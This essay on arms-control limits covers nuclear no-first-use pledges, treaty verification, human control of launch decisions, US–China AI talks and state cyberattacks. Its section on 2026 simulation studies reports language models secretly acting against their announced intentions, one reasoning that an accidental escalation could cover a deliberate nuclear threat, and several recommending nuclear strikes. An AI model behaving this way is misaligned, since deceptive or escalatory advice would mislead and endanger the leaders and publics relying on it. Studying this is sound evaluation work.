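China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use one, at any time or under any circumstances. This limit is about as clear as "no gas", because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion and the promise has no exceptions to argue over. Leonid Brezhnev made a similar pledge for the Soviet Union in June 1982, but Russia dropped it in 1993. India adopted one after its nuclear tests of 1998, although the doctrine it published in 2003 allows a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War NATO planned to use them if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, and Pakistan makes a similar threat against India's larger army.

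### Reading intentions from missiles

A leader can break a no-first-use pledge with one order, and may be able to strike first with the same missiles the country keeps for retaliation. Sceptics usually cite the Soviet pledge. East German military records that became public after 1990 described exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early in a war. Armies rehearse many things their governments hope to avoid, but the records still made such pledges less credible. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in 2019 that the future of his country's pledge would depend on circumstances. China's pledge would be hard to keep if American conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear bases, because waiting for a nuclear attack might leave it without the means to retaliate.

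Inspectors cannot verify a country's intentions, so rivals judge a no-first-use pledge by force posture, meaning the number, type and readiness of the country's weapons. A country that only wants to retaliate needs weapons that can survive an attack, and it can store its warheads apart from its missiles. A country that wants to disarm an enemy by striking first needs many accurate missiles ready to fire. China's intentions have become harder to judge on this basis. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. The United States and Russia each deployed a little over 1,700. Chinese academics told American counterparts that China's no-first-use policy had not changed and that Western assessments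 were exaggerated. The buildup could fit either a changed or an unchanged policy, because a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground also has a reason to build more of them and keep them ready.

A treaty would not remove this doubt. In October 2026 the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told a UN disarmament debate that India was prepared to turn its pledge into a multilateral legal commitment, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That would make breaking the promise more politically damaging, but it would give inspectors nothing more to check.

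### Why nobody has used one since 1945

Most nuclear-armed states have not made a no-first-use pledge, so such pledges cannot be the main reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation, but it works less well for wars that nuclear powers have fought against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition had developed since Hiroshima, and that leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as something a civilised state does not use. Those who explain the restraint by self-interest reply that North Korea and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers, that Vietnam's jungle offered few targets worth a nuclear bomb, and that American leaders did not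 want to set a precedent for other countries.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public shares the taboo against using nuclear weapons. They asked people to imagine an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with either conventional or nuclear missiles. About one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance.

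Sagan and Valentino posed a much harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, the United States was fighting a ground war in Iran, and continuing to Tehran would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the strike when told it would kill 100,000 civilians, as did about 48 percent of a second group told it would kill two million. A third group read about a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000, and about two-thirds of them preferred it to the ground war. The gap of roughly eleven points between the nuclear and conventional attacks with the same death toll is a small sign of an aversion specifically to nuclear weapons.

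Survey respondents are not making decisions in a war, and Tannenwald's argument is mostly about officials. Still, a prohibition that made nuclear use unthinkable should not weaken so much when the odds of success change. The experiments also do not test deterrence, since neither al-Qaeda nor Iran could have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. They suggest that the norm alone might not hold against an enemy that cannot retaliate in kind, just as the norm against gas did not hold in Ethiopia.

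### What satellites, inspectors and seismographs can prove

Limits on the weapons themselves have been much easier to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states have checked compliance with three kinds of agreement: treaties to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, American–Soviet and American–Russian limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests.

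In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to verify the first limits on their missiles, and they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. These could photograph a silo under construction or a submarine in port, but not the number of warheads on a missile inside its silo. Later treaties used counting rules, which assign a number of warheads to something visible. Such rules give up some accuracy so that the other side can confirm the total. Under the START treaty of 1991, a missile of a type listed with ten warheads generally counted as ten, however many it carried. New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many.

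New START allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year, including visits to missile bases to count warheads. The inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts exposed its front end with covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count the objects without learning their design. Both governments also reported the number, type and location of their treaty-limited weapons, which each could check against inspections and satellite images. A single missile in the wrong place would have been evidence of a false declaration.

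Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it, review the layout of the plants and watch them with cameras. Until the 1990s, the inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, so governments gave the agency stronger powers to look for secret sites.

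Nuclear tests can be detected from a distance because they send waves through the ground, sea or air and may release radioactive particles. A worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors for these signs, and analysts work out where they came from.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | How many silos, submarines and bombers a country has, and where | What is inside a silo or under a roof |
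| Counting rules | A total that both sides can confirm from outside | The true number of warheads, where the rule departs from it |
| On-site inspection | How many warheads a chosen missile carries, or whether declared material is still in place | Sites that the government has hidden |
| Seismographs and air sampling | That an explosion took place, where, and often that it was nuclear | Small or muffled tests |

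According to Baker, the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure and caught the few known serious violations, though undiscovered violations would not be in the record. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee that a treaty will survive. The United States concluded that Russia had tested and fielded a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019.

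### Three inspections or seven

Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so both the Soviet Union and the United States accepted that inspectors might have to visit the site of a doubtful tremor. But they disagreed about how much certainty was enough, and in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven.

A hypothetical example shows why better instruments alone could not have settled the dispute. Suppose that 50 doubtful tremors a year come from Soviet territory, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would find the test 6 percent of the time and seven would find it 14 percent of the time, so neither number offers much protection. Now suppose that ten of the 50 are tests, because designing a new weapon takes a series of them. Three visits would find at least one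 about half the time, and seven about 81 percent of the time. A government that fears a single test would refuse both offers, while one that fears only a whole programme might accept either. Governments also have to judge how likely discovery must seem to deter a cheat, and how many foreign visitors a closed country can bear.

Politicians could also choose which technical doubts to stress. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that the effect was real but its importance depended on assumptions about geology, digging and leaks. Opponents of a test ban took the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and concluded that no ban was verifiable. Supporters pointed out how hard decoupling would be and what a state would risk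 if caught.

The science of monitoring nuclear tests improved well before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban in 1996. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the ban's monitoring network. The treaty would allow on-site inspections of suspicious events, but it has never entered into force.

### The end of New START

New START expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so monitoring was already limited during the treaty's last six years. Its end left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring system for the first time in decades.

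In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance could be checked. They did this at a research event in April 2026, using a database at Uppsala University. Some agreements gave an independent body access to verify compliance. Others had states report on themselves, or only gave them a way to raise complaints. The largest group, nearly 40 percent, had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

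They conclude that intrusive inspection requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, and that this time has passed. The timing is consistent with that conclusion. The 40 percent figure is harder to interpret, because a count of agreements gives an obscure pact the same weight as New START. A rule can also survive without oversight if breaches are obvious. The Geneva Protocol, for example, had no inspectors but mostly held between the great powers. A lack of oversight is more worrying when a breach would leave no trace, as with the one rule on AI and nuclear weapons that both the United States and China have stated.

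### Human control over the decision to launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, in the White House's words, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements.

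On any reading, the sentence rules out giving a machine the authority to order a launch by itself. It is narrower than an earlier Western promise. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the warning a leader receives and the options presented. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, trace what happened to the phrase. The United States put it in the draft of a wider declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it before issuing the declaration that November because its allies thought the subject needed more discussion. More than 60 countries, including four with nuclear weapons, endorsed the phrase at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, but China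 did not. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed only to the shorter version, which covers the decision itself.

Suppose a government has promised only that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. One AI system studies satellite data and reports forty incoming missiles. A second estimates which of the country's own missiles will survive, and a third drafts a list of responses with its recommendation at the top. The president has six minutes and picks the first item. The government has kept its promise, although software supplied nearly everything the president knew. Su and colleagues list early warning, intelligence, command systems and missile guidance as places where armed forces may adopt AI. They also point to conventional weapons. Software that helps an army find and destroy mobile missile launchers could push the launchers' owner to fire early, and a rule about the launch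 decision would not cover that software.

Outsiders cannot verify even the narrow promise that a person, not a program, will order any nuclear launch. A missile looks the same in flight either way, and by then the answer would hardly matter. Checking beforehand would mean examining a rival's nuclear command system. Governments may be less willing to open that system than any other, because the access needed to prove compliance would also show a rival how to disable it. An inspector who did get in would learn only how the software worked that day, and it could be changed later. No inspection of the machinery could show whether an officer would question the computer's advice or simply pass it on. Observers can at least count missiles when judging a no-first-use pledge, but human control of launch offers no comparable evidence that a satellite could photograph.

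The promise has also been easy to keep so far, since leaders generally want to make this decision themselves. The pressure to break it comes from their fear that an attack would kill them before they could respond. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leadership was dead, though accounts differ on how much of the process was automated. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that automation can also make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government that valued this effect would have a reason to claim it had less human control than it really did.

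### The UN votes and the talks of 2026

A year after Lima, the UN General Assembly tried a broader rule in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which passed on 1 December 2025. According to the United Nations summary, the resolution demands "human control and oversight" of the whole command, control and communications system, including any part that uses AI. In committee, 115 states voted for it, eight voted against and 44 abstained, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025).

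The United States was among those voting no, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its delegation criticized a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", so it may have been objecting to UN rule-making more than to human control. Such Assembly resolutions do not bind states. In December 2026, 75 states that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at the treaty's first review conference, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

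Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI, as TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After their September meeting in Washington, the two governments published different accounts. The US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's name for AI, with another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that none of this came with verification or enforcement, and compares it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A hotline lets one government tell the other that something was an accident, but it doesn't limit weapons, and the other government still has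 to decide whether to believe the explanation.

The two governments would first have to agree on what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He added that both governments would need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wanted a firmer limit, under which only a human could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without one, each country could use the term to justify a different degree of autonomy, The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style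 safeguards for AI risks*.

Trump and Xi soon provided an example of what he had warned about. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because a clerk who forwards an order is involved in the decision without controlling it. The agreement did not appear in any of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which decisions count or how anyone would monitor them, as TechRadar points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

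### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

These promises do not stop AI from giving advice, so it matters what AI would advise. Three studies in 2026 put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into imaginary nuclear crises and recorded their choices. The studies give very different impressions of whether the models treat first nuclear use as a special threshold.

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

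In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate actual use, because some of the higher options were threats. The models' written reasoning treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a different kind of act, but this seldom stopped them from taking it. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a feature of the game that sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. In Payne's interpretation, the models have a firebreak at total destruction, well above the first use of nuclear weapons.

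GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. None of the three models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

The simulation's forced accidents resemble the incidents at Jaslo in 1939 and Bari in 1943, because only the player who had one knew that it was not a deliberate attack. Officers preferred to treat the wartime incidents as mistakes, while some models planned to exploit the confusion. Claude once reasoned that its own accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

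However, the set-up encouraged escalation. The games had winners, some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not return, and the leaders had assigned personalities, one of them fond of risk. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the story.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario without deterrence. The models advised a country with nuclear weapons on a single decision against an enemy that had none and could not retaliate. The test presented this as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. In the most telling version, the country was already winning and had no need to launch. In English, GPT-5.2 and three others recommended launching in all thirty runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6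 in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 percent to zero when it was asked in Japanese, and it began to mention moral costs that were not in the prompt. Most of the models that nearly always launched in English also did so in Japanese. So some models had a moral reluctance to launch that did not depend on fear of retaliation, though Sonnet's was weak enough to vary with the language. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain the change, but could not inspect the training data.

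Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, got much more cautious answers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model, so only actual use looks like a special threshold here.

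All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched every time in the English version of Touchent's test, where the enemy was defenceless, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games, and hardly ever chose nuclear use in the multiple-choice test. The tasks differed, but the results suggest that a model's restraint depends heavily on whether the task rewards winning and whether the enemy can hit back. None of the studies gave people the same task for comparison, so they cannot show that a human adviser would have been more careful.

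The models' choices also varied with the acting country. In the multiple-choice test, they picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, compared with about 10 percent for the United States. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers written for China cited its no-first-use policy, so a public pledge can at least appear in a model's advice.

When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same advice every time in only 43 percent of cases. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, so a leader who asked only once would see just one of those answers.

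## State cyber operations: from Stuxnet to the list of protected sectors

Governments had no agreed limit on destructive cyber operations when the first famous one was discovered in June 2010. VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found an unfamiliar program on a customer's computers in Iran. Other researchers named it Stuxnet and spent months working out its purpose. It searched for the specific arrangement of industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium, and did almost nothing on other machines. At Natanz it varied the speed of the centrifuges to damage them while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

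### Three attacks and the responses to them

Natanz's control systems had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a USB stick. International inspectors saw Iran remove about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran's engineers may have blamed poor parts, because the software hid what it was doing. In November 2010 the Iranian president admitted that hostile software had harmed some centrifuges. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Neither government has acknowledged this.

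Iran had no obvious way to reply in kind, since it could not reach a comparable nuclear site in either country. But between 2011 and 2013 hackers linked to its Revolutionary Guard flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, disrupting online banking for millions of customers, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*. In August 2012 a malicious program erased data on some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. American officials suspected that Iran was retaliating, either for Stuxnet or for sanctions.

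On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched a cursor move across their screens by itself and open circuit breakers. The intruders had been inside the networks of three regional companies for months. They cut power to about 225,000 customers, erased computers, and flooded a call centre so that people could not report the outage. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for an hour.

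Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first power cut. Western governments took about four years to formally accuse the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The European Union sanctioned the responsible GRU unit in July 2020, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers that October. Russia denies involvement.

The same unit had already done far more damage in June 2017, when it hid a program called NotPetya in an update to tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying could not restore them. It spread through company networks to the Danish shipping line Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. American officials put the worldwide loss at more than $10 billion.

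Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, eight months after the attack. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", objecting to its lack of control, but did not say whether a more precise attack on Ukraine would have been acceptable. It promised consequences, which were sanctions and later criminal charges. Merck's insurers argued that the attack fell under a policy exclusion for "hostile or warlike action", but New Jersey courts rejected this in 2022 and 2023.

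A red line is hard to find in this sequence, because no government had said beforehand what it would not tolerate, and none said afterwards that a particular threshold had been crossed. The two power cuts and NotPetya do look like salami tactics, since the same unit went further each time without meeting a serious response. Ukraine, like Ethiopia in 1935, could not threaten retaliation that its attacker feared.

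Even so, states held back from the worst they might have done, and nobody has conclusively traced a mass killing to a cyber operation. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, list attacks on banks, hospitals, power grids and elections, and warn that states are moving closer to a threshold of death and major destruction. That threshold may be a norm, or it may just reflect how hard it is to kill many people with software when missiles are more reliable.

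### What the UN norm of 2015 forbids

Five months before the first Ukrainian power cut, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) agreed on a report recommending eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The experts came from twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China. One norm, which seemed to cover attacks like the one in Ukraine, says that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or impair its operation. The General Assembly asked all members to be guided by the report, and ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019) describes support for the norms as nearly universal, though they are voluntary.

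The sentence on critical infrastructure, which Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F* reproduces in full, contains a qualification in almost every phrase.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "should not" | This is advice, and the report attaches no penalty to ignoring it |
| "conduct or knowingly support" | A government can say it knew nothing about hackers on its territory |
| "contrary to its obligations under international law" | States disagree about what the law forbids when an operation falls short of an armed attack |
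| "intentionally damages" | An attacker can call damage abroad an accident, as with NotPetya's spread outside Ukraine |
| "otherwise impairs the use and operation" | There is no minimum, so a minute's interruption might count or might not |
| "critical infrastructure" | Each state decides which of its industries are critical |

The third phrase weakens the rule most. It forbids damaging a power grid only when international law already does, so anyone applying the rule must first settle the legal argument that a bright-line rule is supposed to avoid. In 2021 a later UN Group of Governmental Experts added examples of critical infrastructure, such as health care, energy and water, but let each government decide what counts as critical.

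Diplomats usually describe the norms as rules for peacetime. In war the laws of armed conflict apply, and those laws can permit an attack on a power station that supplies an army. Ukraine in December 2015 did not clearly fit either category, because Russia was backing an armed rebellion in the east of the country while denying that it was at war. Stuxnet would also be a difficult case. Natanz supplied no service to the Iranian public, but Iran could still have called the plant critical.

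The norm is more useful for protesting attacks than for preventing them. A government that has established who cut its power can point out that the attacker's own diplomats accepted the norm. But the norm had no visible effect on the GRU, which attacked Ukraine's grid that same year and again the next.

### Sixteen sectors off limits

President Biden tried to set a clearer limit when he met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Criminals had recently shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the east coast of the United States, and the FBI believed they operated from Russia. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden told Putin that certain infrastructure should be "off limits to attack — period — by cyber or any other means" and gave him a list of sixteen sectors. Biden said the United States would respond "with cyber" if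 Russia violated these norms.

Despite the word "period", the list was much less simple than "no gas", because it was the American government's existing catalogue of critical infrastructure. Besides energy and water, the catalogue includes food and agriculture, information technology, and "commercial facilities", which covers hotels, stadiums and shopping centres. Few large American businesses fall outside all sixteen sectors. A shorter list would have left more unprotected, but made it easier to believe that the United States would retaliate for an attack on anything listed.

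Biden was also unclear about the threat. Later in the same press conference he said that he had made no threats, "just simple assertions". He and Putin had asked their experts to work out specific understandings about what was off limits, so what the line covered was still being negotiated. Biden also drew it only after all sixteen sectors had suffered cyberattacks, often by groups operating in Russia, according to Verdict. Putin responded by suggesting that most of the world's attacks came from the United States and other countries. Experts quoted two days later in Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Cyber Red Line Is Prime for Putin Challenge, Experts Say* (2021) expected Putin to test the line.

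The first test came sixteen days later, on 2 July, when REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, broke into the American software company Kaseya and through it reached as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden telephoned Putin a week later to demand action. REvil's websites soon disappeared, which neither government explained, and then came back. American newspapers reported that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, diverted traffic away from one of them in October.

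In September 2021 another gang, BlackMatter, locked the computers of New Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa, despite having publicly promised not to attack critical infrastructure. The cooperative protested that it was part of the food supply, which was on Biden's list. The hackers answered that it did not fall under their rules, which covered things like power stations and water treatment. The gang's definition of critical infrastructure was narrower than Biden's, and the company had no way to appeal.

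Russia eventually acted in January 2022, when its security service arrested fourteen people it linked to REvil and said it was responding to an American request. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and by April a Russian official was complaining that Washington had closed the channel for cyber talks. The experts never published an agreed list of protected sectors.

The effect of Biden's warning is uncertain. No public evidence shows the Russian state shutting down American infrastructure in the months after Geneva, but it had not done so in the months before either. The arrests suggest that contact between the two governments could restrain criminals for a while, whatever the wording of the list. In January 2024, a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed to have tampered with water controls in Texas, where a tank overflowed in the town of Muleshoe. The American security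 company Mandiant later connected the group to the GRU unit behind the Ukrainian power cuts. Water was on the list, but few presidents would risk a confrontation over an overflowing tank in a small town.

### Access planted before any attack

In May 2023 Microsoft and the US government revealed that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had got into infrastructure on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. A fuller warning in February 2024 said that the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had stayed inside some of them for at least five years. They used little malware and worked with stolen passwords and the systems' own tools, so their activity resembled an employee's.

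American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. They are not publicly known to have switched anything off, so the operation falls outside rules on use, including the UN norm, which covers damage and impairment. A rule against first deployment might have covered it, since the access was in place and ready. China denies responsibility and calls the accusation an American invention. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

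Few governments that can plant software in a rival's infrastructure have an interest in forbidding the practice. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed software inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Such access is hard to give up because it takes a long time to build. Hackers who wait until a war begins may find no way in, whereas a missile can be pointed at a new target in minutes.

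The same intrusion can also serve either espionage or sabotage. An intruder who wants to read a company's documents has to get in, steal an administrator's password and map the network. One who wants to cut off the power does the same before working towards the control system, so the defender sees the same activity until the last steps. US agencies judged Volt Typhoon's purpose partly from its choice of victims, because a small water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort. That inference would be much weaker for an intrusion into a military network, which holds many such secrets.

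*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, describes how a state could mistake cyber espionage for preparation for an attack and decide to strike first. Analysts worry most about intruders in the networks that control nuclear weapons. A spy there who only wanted to confirm that no launch was coming could frighten the other side into believing that it was about to lose its missiles.

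### Why finding an attack does not identify the attacker

Detecting a cyberattack may be easy when it cuts off the power, but even physical damage can pass for an ordinary fault, as it did with Iran's broken centrifuges. Attribution takes longer and depends on different evidence. Investigators compare the code with earlier attacks, trace the servers that the intruders rented and look at the hours they worked. An attacker can fake some of this evidence. When hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, their program contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged GRU officers with the attack.

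The best evidence may come from spying on the attackers. Dutch intelligence officers reportedly broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and used a security camera to watch people entering its office. A government with such pictures can be nearly certain who is responsible. But it cannot publish them without losing access to the camera, so other governments have to take its word. The transparency–security trade-off arises again here, this time for the government making the accusation.

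The UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed in 2015 that tracing a cyber operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Hackers may have taken over a server there, or they may be local criminals whose government tolerates them. War on the Rocks notes that to support a threat of retaliation, a government needs to identify the attacker both quickly and confidently.

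In the earlier example of a challenger and a defender, the chance of retaliation was 0.49, about enough to make the challenger indifferent. If the defender also identifies the culprit only seven times in ten, the chance falls to 0.34. The challenger still gains 10 if it escapes retaliation and loses 10 if it doesn't, so it now gains about 3 on average by attacking.

### Whether people see cyberattacks as a separate category

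A cyberattack and an air strike could do the same damage to a power plant. Leaders who judged attacks only by their effects would respond to both in the same way. But if the means also matter, there may be a natural line between cyberattacks and armed force, like the one Schelling saw between gas and other weapons. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) call these two views effects-based and means-based.

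Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested how the American public would respond to an attack on a US power plant. Their experiment, described in slides by Schneider (2018), used nine scenarios in which the attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear and the harm ranged from economic damage to loss of life. This let them change the weapon while holding the harm constant. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), they reported that respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when the harm was comparable.

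Such a gap makes a cyberattack less likely to start a war, but it also weakens a line against cyberattacks, because an attacker can expect a milder response than it would get for bombing the same plant. The gap separates cyberattacks from physical attacks, with no similar gap among cyberattacks themselves. A survey study described in Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* found "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack"; support for harsher retaliation rose gradually with severity. "No cyber operations" would therefore be the closest counterpart to "no gas", but it would outlaw spying, which no major power is likely to give up.

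Players in wargames have tended to hold back as well. Schneider studied six games that the US Naval War College ran for officials and experts between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. In a different game, reported by The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, people acting as China's leaders preferred to wait, collect intelligence and lobby other governments. In a survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted an escalatory offensive response.

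Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp", a way to respond to a crisis without using military force. The events of June 2019 fit this conclusion well. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States attacked Iranian military computers instead. A review by the Institute for Defense Analyses notes that the claim rests on Jensen and Valeriano's own study of rival states, and on simulations and surveys.

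Online survey respondents do not make government decisions, but practitioners seem to hold similar views. In the survey experiments in *The cyber spiral?*, practitioners saw activity in cyberspace as decidedly less escalatory than traditional military action. Governments also have a practical reason for restraint. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) argues that a government may not have a working cyber weapon for the right target when it wants to retaliate, and that the effects are uncertain and often small. The article disputes the view of senior American officials, who told Congress in 2017 that both sides in a crisis would have an incentive to strike first.

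*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame in which 580 players faced a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and others had both or neither. Fear of the vulnerability did not push players into using nuclear weapons early. But teams with a way into the enemy's system became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams wanted to automate launch decisions or delegate them to lower commanders, which would undermine the promise that a leader will always make that decision.

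Healey and Jervis think much of the disagreement comes from treating the risk as constant. They argue that in quiet periods, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a way to act without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities can increase the danger, since each side may want to use its access before losing it. Most of the real-world record comes from quiet periods. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, but the record includes no war between major powers.

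### Constant contact instead of thresholds

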